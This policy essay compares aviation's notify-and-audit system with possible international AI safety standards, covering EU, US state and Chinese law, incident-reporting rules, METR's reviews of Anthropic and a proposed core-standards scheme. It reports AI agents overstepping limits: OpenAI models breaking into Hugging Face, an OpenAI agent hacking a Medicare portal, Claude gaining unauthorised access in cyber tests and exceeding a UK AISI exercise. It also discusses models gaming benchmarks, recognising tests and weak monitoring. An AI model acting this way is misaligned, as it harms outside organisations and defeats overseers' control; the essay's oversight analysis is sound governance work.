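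National governments have been slow too. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission about their contact points for market surveillance (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Aviation auditors would recognise the problem, since they also see states that have a good regulation but no office to apply it.

The Act does ban a few things outright. On 2 December 2026 it added prohibitions on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent and on those that generate child sexual abuse material. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, describes both. These bans limit what a system may do, but they don't address the catastrophic risks that most proposals for an international standard focus on.

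### Three American states

California passed the first of three similar laws, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). New York followed with the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. All three apply to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk at a tenth of that amount.

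Under these laws, a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework describing how it decides that a model could cause a catastrophe and what it does about the risk. The laws define a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Each company chooses its own thresholds and can be fined for breaking its own framework, so two companies could treat the same dangerous capability quite differently and both obey the law. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes California's approach as starting with structured transparency to build up evidence for later regulation.

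In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a bill that would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that removed this ban and, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, signed them in March 2026. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* gives the original maximum fines as $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones. The amended law sets them at $1 million and $3 million. Nearly 200 governments will find it harder to agree on a limit on deployment than New York's politicians, who could not keep one in a state law.

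Each framework must also describe how the company incorporates national and international standards. Under these laws, a company would therefore have to explain in its framework how it approaches an international AI safety standard as soon as one existed, but it would not have to follow it.

Illinois has gone furthest towards recording deviations. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must report any material deviation from the law's requirements on frameworks and transparency, and explain the reasons for it. Article 38 of the Chicago Convention never required states to give reasons. However, the Illinois reports will cover companies that fall short of Illinois law, so a foreign government won't learn from them how Illinois law compares with other laws.

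### China

China has regulated generative AI services for the public since August 2023. Providers must keep certain content out of their models' answers. In 2024 the national cybersecurity standards committee specified that a model should refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it ought to answer. Since September 2025 providers have also had to label AI-generated content. China has no single AI law, although the State Council put one on its legislative plan in 2023.

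The refusal rates are the clearest numerical limits on model behaviour in this material, and a government with a weaker threshold, say 90%, would know exactly what to declare. But the forbidden content includes incitement to subvert state power as well as terrorism and violence, and democracies would not accept the whole list as a safety standard. Other states could adopt the refusal rates more easily than the list.

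| Material | Force | Manages risk or limits models? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 and 42006 | Voluntary | Manages risk |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | Binding since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | Mostly manages risk |
| EU prohibitions | Binding, with two added in December 2026 | Limits |
| California | In force since January 2026 | Manages risk |
| New York | In force from January 2027 | Manages risk |
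| Illinois | Registration from January 2027, frameworks and audits from 2028 | Manages risk |
| China's rules for generative AI | Binding measures, with technical standards | Both |

Governments could agree most quickly on rules about risk management, since the EU and the three states already ask for similar documents. But states adopted laws and procedures to meet aviation and money-laundering standards much faster than they changed what they did, and they would probably respond the same way to an AI standard that consists entirely of procedures. A limit on models would give inspectors something more definite to test, if they can get access and the tests are good enough.

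### The labels ISO and IEC already use

Standards bodies have a simple way to record how far a national standard departs from an international one. ISO/IEC's *Regional or national adoption of International Standards and other International Deliverables* (2005), a guide for those bodies, sets out three labels:

- **Identical:** the national standard has the same technical content, structure and wording, apart from small edits such as a decimal point in place of a decimal comma. Anything that complies with one standard complies with the other.
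- **Modified:** the national standard contains technical deviations, and the national body has clearly identified and explained them.
- **Not equivalent:** the national body has not clearly identified its changes, or only a minority of the international provisions remain. This does not count as adopting the standard.

The guide is old but still current, and the catalogue entry for ISO/IEC (2005) gives a confirmation date of October 2023.

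These labels usefully reward disclosure. A standard is "modified" if the national body lists and explains a change, but "not equivalent" if it buries the same change in a rewritten text. Filing a difference with ICAO brings no comparable benefit in an audit. The guide argues that a visible deviation tends to disappear because people keep asking whether it is still necessary, while a hidden one can outlast its justification. That is sensible, but it depends on somebody asking. In 2025, Portugal's list of aviation differences still included an entry with a change due by the end of 2009.

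The labels are less informative about whether a national standard is stricter or weaker than the international one. "Modified" covers standards that have weaker requirements, have stricter requirements, change part of the text, or offer an alternative. Aviation's three categories separate these cases. The guide also warns that seemingly insignificant changes by two countries can add up, so that a product acceptable in one is unacceptable in the other.

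More importantly, a label compares only the texts of two documents. If a national body published ISO/IEC 42001 word for word, the label would be "identical" no matter how many companies followed the standard. The guide excludes the use of standards in legislation and their adoption in technical regulations, so it wouldn't apply to the EU's AI Act or California's law. A difference under the Chicago Convention covers national practice as well as national rules. An AI register that copied only the ISO and IEC labels would miss differences in practice, where the aviation record is weakest.

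### Classifying a rule on incident reports

Suppose an international standard required developers to report serious AI incidents to a national authority within 72 hours. This table shows what a register would contain if it covered only the deadline. The EU row uses the code of practice's deadlines, which vary with the type of harm.

| Rule | Deadline | Label |
|---|---|---|
| New York | 72 hours | Conforms |
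| Illinois | 72 hours | Conforms |
| California | 15 days | Weaker |
| An imaginary state | 24 hours | Stricter |
| EU code of practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Stricter for infrastructure, weaker for the rest |

The EU row already needs two labels, and California's arguably does too. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, California gives the developer 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which may be the police. New York and Illinois have the same rule. California's deadline is shorter than the imaginary standard's in these urgent cases, but five times as long in all others. Labelling California only "weaker" would fit its main deadline but mislead readers about the emergencies that people worry about most.

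The deadline also depends on when the clock starts. Suppose a developer notices something odd on day 0, has enough facts for a reasonable belief that an incident occurred on day 2, and completes its investigation on day 10. Illinois allows 72 hours from the reasonable belief, so the report is due on day 5. New York allows 72 hours from a determination or from a reasonable belief and doesn't specify which applies when they differ, so the report could be due on day 5 or day 13, as much as eight days later than in Illinois. A court would probably choose the earlier date, since a developer could otherwise gain time by investigating slowly. California allows 15 days from "discovering" the incident, which could mean day 2 or day 10, so the report is due on day 17 or day 25.

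Definitions matter even more. The three states require reports of four things:

- death or injury caused by somebody stealing, altering or gaining access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

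In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face on their own, outside the test environment. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post, 高 reports. If the break-in injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, the American definitions would probably cover it only if the models had also deceived OpenAI to get around its controls. The EU's definition is broader because it includes serious harm to property and has no billion-dollar threshold. The EU's duty to report had been in force for almost a year, but the Commission could not enforce it until August. By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

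A country with a slow reporting deadline and a broad definition of an incident could easily learn of more incidents than one with a fast deadline and a narrow definition. Suppose 20 worrying incidents happen in a year and only one injures anyone. A country with a 72-hour deadline that covers only injuries would receive one report, while a country that allows 15 days but covers all 20 incidents would receive 20. The register above would mark the second country as the weaker one.

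California's law defines "critical safety incident" twice. In the part on reporting, the theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury, while in the part that protects whistleblowers, damage to property is enough. Somebody who used the whistleblower definition to fill in an international form would overstate what developers have to report.

All three laws require every developer above the computing threshold to report incidents, but the fines for failing to report apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. A smaller company with a very capable model could therefore ignore the duty without being fined under these provisions. The answer "72 hours" on a form would not show this gap in the penalties either.

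A declaration would need separate entries comparing at least the definition, when the clock starts, the deadline, the companies covered and the penalty with the standard. Filing five entries instead of what looked like one number makes the register more laborious, and in aviation many governments fall behind on filings that take a lot of work.

### Who would file for the United States?

Normally, only the federal government could file an international declaration for the United States, but no federal law requires frontier developers to report incidents. The government could declare that it has no rule, which would be accurate about federal law but misleading about American companies. It could also list the states one by one, or claim that the country conforms because the largest developers are all subject to New York's law.

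The last claim is partly right. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's analysis, finds that the three states use the same basic template and that a common model is emerging. New York's law applies to any frontier model developed, deployed or operated even partly in the state, and few companies will want to withdraw from New York. California's law has no such territorial limit, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). But incident reports go to state offices, which may pass them to the federal government but don't have to. The federal government could therefore declare, without having seen any of the reports, that American companies report within 72 hours.

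The federal government, which would be responsible for filing, might also prefer not to cite state laws as the country's compliance while trying to weaken them. IAPP reports that a White House order seeks to limit state AI laws through lawsuits and cuts in broadband funding. Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, said when signing the law that "Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation", according to the Daily Herald. If the federal government succeeded in court, an entry reporting conformity could suddenly become false, and somebody would have to notice and amend it.

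In the EU, by contrast, the AI Office supervises general-purpose models for all 27 members. The members could file one common declaration, as they did for aviation's carbon scheme. An international standard would have to accept both arrangements, perhaps by letting a federal state file separately for each territory that has its own rules.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

A register of differences records what states declare, but no government has to act on it. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a design with a built-in penalty. States would create an International AI Organization, modelled on ICAO, the International Maritime Organization and the FATF. It would set minimum standards and certify countries whose regulation meets them. Each country's own regulator would continue to license and inspect companies.

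Participating states would then restrict trade with countries that had no certificate, including any that refused to regulate AI. They would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from those countries. They could also stop exporting to them the inputs that AI developers need, above all specialised chips.

Sanctions usually face a collective-action problem, because each government would rather let others bear the cost of enforcing them. The proposal would therefore make enforcement a condition of the certificate, after some lead time. Suppose countries A, B and C have certificates and D does not. If A keeps buying D's products, A loses its own certificate, and B and C must restrict trade with A or risk losing theirs. A government that wanted to ignore the rules without facing trade restrictions would have to persuade many others to drop them at the same time.

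The design has advantages over aviation's. In aviation, the United States and the EU decide separately which foreign airlines to restrict, and smaller countries complain that powerful states are judging them. Under this design, an international body would make the assessment and every member would apply the same consequence. The certificate also lets states with leading AI companies keep foreign inspectors away from those companies' secrets, because domestic regulators supervise them directly. Countries without the staff to supervise developers could ask the organisation to do it for them, which partly answers the complaint that states are punished for being poor.

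### What a certificate does with partial compliance

In the summary of the proposal, a jurisdiction either has a certificate or doesn't, but few countries would fit either category neatly. A country might meet 19 of 20 standards but report incidents within 15 days instead of 72 hours. Refusing the certificate would cut off its AI trade over a fairly minor difference, and other governments would be reluctant to do that to a large trading partner. Granting it would make the incident-reporting standard optional in practice. If the organisation decided case by case, governments would lobby it, as EU negotiators apparently did over their banking grade.

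An all-or-nothing certificate also discourages candour. A government that declares a weaker aviation rule may suffer some embarrassment and restrictions on certain licences, but under this proposal a government that declares a weaker AI rule might lose access to chips. The larger the penalty, the more a government gains by describing a weak rule as an equivalent one, so the organisation would have to rely heavily on its own checks. Either of two changes would soften the penalty enough to make honest filing plausible. The scheme could include an intermediate status, like the FATF's grey list, for countries that are correcting their failings, or it could reserve the trade penalty for failures on a few core standards and let countries register differences from the rest.

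Trade law is another difficulty. According to ISO/IEC, the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade recognises legitimate reasons for departing from an international standard, including national security and fundamental technological problems. A country that lost its certificate could argue that it deviated for one of these reasons. Trager and colleagues devote an appendix to the problem. They could reply that importers have security interests too. But a ban on every product that embodies uncertified AI would be much harder to defend than a ban on one dangerous model.

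The import ban is also so broad that it would be hard to apply. An aircraft's nationality is marked on its fuselage, but customs officers can't tell from a machine part whether the engineer who designed it used an uncertified model, and ordinary businesses use AI much more widely than they did in 2023. A ban limited to direct access to the models would be easier to apply, though it would put less pressure on countries that mainly export goods.

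The scheme also depends on which states join. If a leading AI power stayed out, its customers would have to choose between the certificate and that country's models, and many would probably choose the models. Under the proposal, a small group of states would start the scheme and others would join later. This makes agreement easier, but the early members have the most to lose. The scheme covers only civilian AI, meaning everything except systems built under a state's direct authority for purposes such as defence and intelligence. A commercial model that an army later buys would therefore still count as civilian, and governments may well resist foreign scrutiny of how they regulate it.

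### Narrower alternatives from 2025 and 2026

More recent initiatives use market access in narrower ways. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to restrict a particular model's access to the EU market. It judges the provider and the model rather than a whole country, so a partial failure can have a partial consequence. But this is still one large market applying its own law, which revives the complaint about powerful states. Macron's suggestion at the Bridgetown summit, that market access should depend on accepting the Paris Call's principles, would be open to more governments but easy to satisfy, because accepting principles requires no change in regulation. The invitation by Finland, Norway and others to explore a new international institution leaves the question of penalties open. Uuk reports that Brussels is considering a global deal on AI now that the American midterm elections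 are over.

The American state laws contain a more modest mechanism that could handle partial compliance better than a certificate. Each lets a developer meet the state's rule on incident reports by following a designated federal rule instead, if the federal rule is "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's. Aviation uses almost the same test for recognising foreign pilots' licences. Illinois adds that the federal rule must require equivalent independent audits, so a federal law could satisfy California and New York but not Illinois.

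None of the three laws extends this to foreign or international rules. If they did, a state could accept another country's incident reports while rejecting its audits, which would give that country a reason to improve its audits. Companies would benefit from each rule their government brought up to the standard, even if its other rules still fell short. The penalty for falling short would only be duplicate paperwork, so governments might declare their differences honestly, but it may not be enough to make a reluctant government change its law.

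## Whether outsiders can check AI compliance, and where the comparison fails

A penalty for falling short, whether duplicate paperwork or lost access to chips, works only if somebody can tell that a state has fallen short. Nobody has yet audited a state's regulation of AI the way ICAO audits aviation authorities. But outsiders have begun to examine AI developers. National regulators would have to do the same work, and anyone auditing a state would have to judge it.

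The most detailed published examples come from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models. During 2026 it repeatedly reviewed the safety claims of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

### What METR could see at Anthropic

Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of the February edition and agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause one by automating research, but thought Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to establish this. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model, and METR criticised its sample size, its framing and its coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

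The October review covered misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of its August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm had been low in July. They attributed this mainly to the models not yet being capable enough, and less to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They considered the report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence.

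Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They had seen examples, withheld from the public version, that made the company's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists other ways to miss a problem. Models may recognise more often than the company believes that they are being tested, and they may have stronger hidden abilities. Ajeya Cotra of METR writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training simply taught the models to game them.

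A conclusion that rests on limited capabilities also has to be renewed often, and METR's next assessment suggested that capabilities were growing unusually fast. From 12 August to 29 October, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff inside Anthropic, and they held about fifteen interviews there, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw far more than the October reviewers had. The internal data included training metrics, computing power, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for a future one, according to METR's list, which Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

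METR compared the recent pace of improvement on well-specified tasks with the pace between March 2024 and October 2025:

| Estimate | Pace (earlier pace = 1) |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's index of benchmark scores | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |

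METR guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If an international standard had required extra precautions once a developer's rate of progress doubled, METR could not have said with confidence, even after eleven weeks inside Anthropic, whether the company had reached that threshold. An aviation auditor rarely faces this problem, because a state either has a surveillance programme or doesn't, and the auditor can find out from the records.

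The public saw much less than METR did. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a respectable reason, similar to ICAO's reason for keeping security audits secret. But METR also reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

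The terms had at least improved since METR's earlier pilot with several companies, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In that pilot, any participant could withdraw partway through, and METR noted redactions explicitly only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. By November, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether the findings depended on that material. METR took no payment for the November assessment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens (the units in which companies measure model use). METR has received access and tokens from several of the companies it assesses. A company that dislikes one review can decline the next, whereas by 2009 no state was on record as having refused an ICAO audit.

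### What the access turned up

METR's access revealed things that outsiders would otherwise have missed. In its public report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. Anthropic was less certain in the internal version, which *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes. Its central estimate there was just below two, and although it thought this more likely too high than too low, it also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

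The public version contained nothing false, but it gave readers a firmer impression than the company's own analysts had. An aviation auditor looks for the same kind of gap when comparing a state's declaration with its inspection files. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

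Preparing for an outside review also exposed a gap in Anthropic's own checks. In July the company had disclosed three incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff noticed in August, while assembling material for METR, that the search had missed a set of transcripts. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated filter flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the company found no other case as serious.

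Inspectors could not read 9.2 million transcripts by hand, so some use of AI is unavoidable. But a regulator would want to check a sample with its own model, because a flaw in Claude could affect both the behaviour under investigation and the search for it.

### How Australia learned of a breach

In June 2026 an internal agent at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages. OpenAI had asked the agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, it hacked the Medicare portal of another, Services Australia, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI told the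 government that it had found no evidence that the agent accessed personal information.

| Stage, in Australian time | Delay |
|---|---|
| From the breach (19 June) to OpenAI's internal record of it (by 12 August) | Up to 54 days |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to Services Australia (10 September) | At least 29 days |
| From the email to word reaching the prime minister's office | 9 days |

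OpenAI discovered the breach while reviewing past training and test runs after its models broke into Hugging Face. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), the company wanted to finish its investigation before giving agencies a detailed account, and later accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia provides for tip-offs from the public. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised both the delay and the choice of mailbox, and ordered an urgent review.

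A duty to report within 72 hours of discovery would have brought the news forward by about 26 days. It would not have shortened the first 54 days, because the 72 hours would begin only when OpenAI noticed what its agent had done. For this kind of incident, how well a developer monitors its own models matters more than the reporting deadline that a government registers.

Under Article 26 of the Chicago Convention, the country where an aircraft crashes normally opens the inquiry if the accident involves death, serious injury or a serious technical defect. This makes sense because wreckage is hard to overlook, but a hacked server may look normal for months. Australia was among the last to know about the breach it suffered. It depended on a foreign company to volunteer the information, and the United States, where that company is based, had no federal law requiring the company to share it.

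### Why a state audit is a different job

METR's reviews of Anthropic are like an inspector's visit to an airline. ICAO's auditors examine the authority that sends the inspector. An equivalent audit for AI would check whether a state's regulator can demand unredacted records, employs people who can interpret them, and has ever made a developer change anything.

These questions are easier to answer than whether a model is safe, and answering them requires access to fewer company secrets. In the Medicare case, Services Australia's staff read OpenAI's email about a day and a half after it arrived, during a daily check of the inbox, and senior officials heard more than a week later. An auditor could have found that weakness beforehand by asking where a foreign developer should report an emergency and who would read the message at night.

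National testing can do harm, so a state audit would also have to cover that risk. Britain's AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access deliberately left on and the model's cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. The institute published a report on the incident and no longer enables internet access by default. The institute had more technical expertise than most governments could assemble, so a scheme that encouraged dozens of authorities to run their own tests would need rules for testing safely.

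If audits examine states rather than developers, a state could pass every question while its inspectors remained unable to recognise a dangerous model. In aviation, a competent inspector usually knows what a well-maintained engine looks like. Cotra doubts that anyone has comparable knowledge about loss of control of AI. Cotra also argues that companies' safety claims are too vague to verify or disprove, and that outsiders should concentrate for now on producing and publishing evidence. If Cotra is right, the first audits of states could establish who has examined a developer's models and with what powers, but not much about whether the models are safe.

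### Where the comparison with aviation holds and where it breaks

Most differences between AI and aviation don't matter here. A notify-and-audit design works when a foreign government can learn about a deviation and then protect itself, by adjusting its own practice or refusing the flight. Better design could reduce the delay or expense that some differences add to this process, but a difference that leaves the foreign government with no useful response undermines the design itself.

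### A model need not land anywhere

Inspectors can board a foreign aircraft when it lands and check its papers, but a developer can use its best model entirely in-house, where no foreign official will encounter it. This already affects what outsiders can measure. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise continued at its old rate. That argument fails once the internal models are included.

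A model kept in-house can also affect people outside the company. The agent that reached the Medicare portal was internal, so Australia could not have avoided the breach by banning OpenAI's products.

The best reply is that inspections at foreign airports never revealed most of what matters in aviation, which is why ICAO sends auditors to the national authority. AI auditors could likewise go to the authority in the developer's home country, and METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic show that a company can let outsiders examine its internal data without giving them its models. The difference between AI and aviation is one of degree, as long as the home state has the power to inspect internal use and lets auditors verify that it does.

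If the home state refuses, however, foreign governments cannot stop a company there from running a model in its own data centre. In aviation, when Japan and South Korea lost confidence in Thailand's regulator, they could stop Thai airlines from adding flights.

### Young tests and moving targets

Aviation's standards are based on decades of accident investigations, yet researchers still cannot show how many crashes ICAO's audits have prevented. AI safety has far less evidence, because most tests for dangerous behaviour are only a few years old and the catastrophe they are meant to predict has not happened.

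ICAO, however, adopted its first standards in the 1940s, before the evidence was mature and before jet airliners entered service, and improved them as investigators learned from crashes. AI regulators could do the same with incidents, and there were many in 2026. They may learn more about internal monitoring from the investigations of the Medicare and Hugging Face cases than from another year of laboratory tests.

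This reply depends on tests improving faster than the models they measure. In a METR study from 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that measuring these capabilities is also becoming more difficult. A test that every new model passes cannot distinguish a capable model from a much more capable one, so developers have to keep making harder tests.

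A model may also behave better because it recognises the test. Airlines tidy their records before an audit, but an auditor can ask for files from three years ago, and a wing performs the same whether or not an inspector is watching. The nearest equivalent for AI is to search transcripts of ordinary use, as Anthropic did, instead of relying on staged exercises. This helps with behaviour a model has already shown, but much less with rare behaviour that would appear only in a situation nobody has yet created.

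The immaturity of the tests is therefore a more serious problem for limits on what models may do than for rules about process, such as keeping transcripts or reporting incidents, which an inspector can check today. If a state declared that no model under its jurisdiction could help somebody build a biological weapon, its auditors would need a test that both sides trusted, and a flawed test could still pass a model that was able to help.

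### An annual rulebook for models that change within weeks

ICAO's policy is to amend an Annex no more than once a year, and a new provision takes about two years to adopt. Leading AI models change within weeks. Even METR, which needs no votes from governments, struggles to keep up. It published its judgement of Anthropic's models of 15 July on 5 November, 16 weeks later. By then Anthropic had released another model, Claude Opus 5.5.

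The speed of rule-making is a difference of degree between aviation and AI, because aviation has found ways to move faster than its usual timetable. During the pandemic, states filed hundreds of temporary differences within weeks. For dangerous goods, the Annex contains a short general duty and refers to technical instructions that ICAO can update more quickly. An AI standard could likewise set a stable duty to test for certain dangers and list the current tests in a separate document.

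Faster updates could create more differences between national rules and the international standards. Many states already struggle to keep their aviation laws in line with the Annexes. But only the few states that host frontier developers would need to follow every change in the test methods. The others could file much simpler declarations until a frontier developer set up in their territory.

Old audit results are a harder problem, because AI changes faster than aviation. An ICAO score can still be useful to a foreign government after more than ten years, since aircraft and airports change slowly. At the pace METR estimated, Anthropic's models now improve about as much in one year as they previously did in two. A two-year-old assessment of how a state supervises its AI developers might be based on inspectors who had never seen a model like the current ones.

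### The few states that matter most

Almost 200 states have airlines or airports to supervise, so a world average of their audit scores means something, whatever its flaws. Developers of frontier AI are concentrated in a handful of countries, above all the United States and China. Suppose 100 states joined an AI scheme. The two that hosted nearly all frontier developers scored 40%, and the other 98, which had almost nothing to supervise, scored 90%. The average would be

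(2 × 40 + 98 × 90) ÷ 100 = 89%

If the two low-scoring states accounted for 90% of frontier development, an average weighted by each state's share of that development would be 45%. The scheme's managers could report 89% while nearly all frontier development took place under weak supervision.

Weighting the scores, or publishing the important states separately, would fix the statistic. The concentration of AI development also makes auditing easier. METR's assessment took roughly 28 person-weeks. At that rate, about a dozen full-time people could examine ten developers twice a year, while ICAO has 114 auditors on its roster. A full review would cover more subjects than METR's did and take longer, but money need not be the obstacle it is in aviation.

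The main difficulty is imposing sanctions. In aviation, the most effective penalties came from states with large markets, which restricted airlines from states with smaller markets that had few ways to retaliate. In AI, the states whose compliance matters most have the large markets and the best models. A small country that excluded American models might hurt its own economy more than the American one.

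Experience in banking and health is discouraging. The EU kept its exemption for derivatives for more than a decade after the Basel Committee gave it a poor grade, and the United States rejected the 2024 health amendments without any formal penalty. Neither needed to hide its deviation, because disclosing it had few consequences.

The leading states could restrain each other. The United States and China each have reason to worry about what the other's developers are building, and each might open its regulator to inspection in return for the same access. Such a bargain could work, but it would resemble arms control more than ICAO because it would rest on two rivals' fear of each other. If either withdrew, no other country or bloc could easily use access to its own market to bring it back. The comparison with aviation therefore fails on sanctions, and a better register would not fix that. A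 scheme could still inform the public and the legislatures of the leading states, which may be the only ones able to make those states change their policies.

### When one state's lapse harms everyone

A substandard airline mostly endangers its passengers and crew and people on the ground below. Travellers can choose another airline, and governments can refuse it entry. But a sufficiently capable AI system that escaped its developer's control or was stolen could do damage in countries that had never allowed it in, and the Medicare breach was a minor example of this.

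Suppose five states host frontier developers and each has a 1% chance per year of a lapse that causes a global disaster. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9%

If four of the states then cut their risk to 0.1%, the total falls to

1 − (0.99 × 0.999⁴) = 1.4%

The one unreformed state now accounts for about 70% of the remaining risk, and the other states can do little more at home to reduce it. These numbers are invented, and real risks would not be independent, since developers copy one another's methods and mistakes. But the example shows why a high compliance rate is less reassuring for AI than for aviation.

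They also contain the best reply, which is that a partial scheme would still be worth having, because four of the five states removed more than two thirds of the danger without the fifth. Aviation has a milder version of the problem, which is one reason states may not file differences from the rules of flight over the high seas.

When the possible harm is limited, a deviation that a state openly declares still gives other countries useful information. If Australia had known that a foreign state let its developers test agents on the open internet, it could have tightened the security of its own servers. This argument for allowing deviations fails for standards meant to prevent catastrophe. If a government learned that another state did not require developers to protect their most dangerous models from theft, it could do almost nothing at home to reduce the danger. A right to deviate would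 therefore defeat the purpose of such a standard, even if every state declared its deviations honestly. Drafters could make these few requirements core standards, from which no state may deviate, but core standards do not bind a state that does not join the agreement.

### State aircraft and military AI

Article 3 of the Chicago Convention excludes "state aircraft", which include those used in military, customs and police services. Governments promise only to have "due regard" for the safety of civil aircraft when they regulate state aircraft. ICAO's standards therefore don't govern how an air force trains its pilots or maintains its fighters, and its auditors don't examine these practices.

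Governments would almost certainly demand a similar exclusion for AI. Trager and colleagues' proposal already covers only civilian AI. In aviation the exclusion does limited harm because fighters and airliners are different machines. The boundary is much less clear for a general-purpose model, since the same model can help both an accountant and an intelligence analyst. A military model that copied itself onto civilian servers would endanger everyone, regardless of its legal status.

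A defender of the comparison can point out that private companies build today's leading models and sell them mostly to civilians. A scheme could cover those models from the start of training, however armies used them later, and so reach most frontier development. The military exclusion would then leave a gap about as large as the one aviation has had since the 1940s.

That holds only while governments leave frontier development to companies. A state could place a developer's most advanced project under its defence ministry, whether to avoid scrutiny or for ordinary military reasons. An airline absorbed into an air force would lose its passengers, but a developer under a defence ministry could keep its chips and researchers and continue the same work outside the standard. If the strongest models moved into such programmes, states could comply fully with a civilian standard that no longer covered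 the systems it was written to control.

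## A notify-and-audit scheme for AI, worked through

The scheme below combines mechanisms already used in aviation, banking and money-laundering control with published ideas for AI. No government has proposed it. It builds on a proposal by Trager and colleagues, in which an international body assesses states while national regulators supervise developers. Under their proposal, a state is either certified or not. This scheme would instead require states to meet a few core standards and let them register differences from the rest. The deadlines, grades and percentages are illustrative.

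### A short list of core standards

A standard belongs on the core list if it meets two conditions. A foreign government that knew about a deviation would still be unable to protect itself, and an auditor could check compliance with methods that exist today. Four candidates seem to qualify:

- Developers protect the weights of their most capable models against theft.
- A national regulator has the legal power to see a developer's internal models and records, and to halt training, use or release.
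- The state promptly warns other governments of serious incidents that affect them.
- The state admits the scheme's auditors and shows them unredacted evidence.

The last is on the list because nobody could check the other three without it.

A ban on models that can help build a biological weapon meets the first condition but not yet the second, because the tests are too immature. Leaving such an important rule off the core list is uncomfortable, but it could start as an ordinary standard, and members could move it to the list once they trusted the tests. The founding agreement would have to name the core standards, since lawyers still disagree about whether aviation has any.

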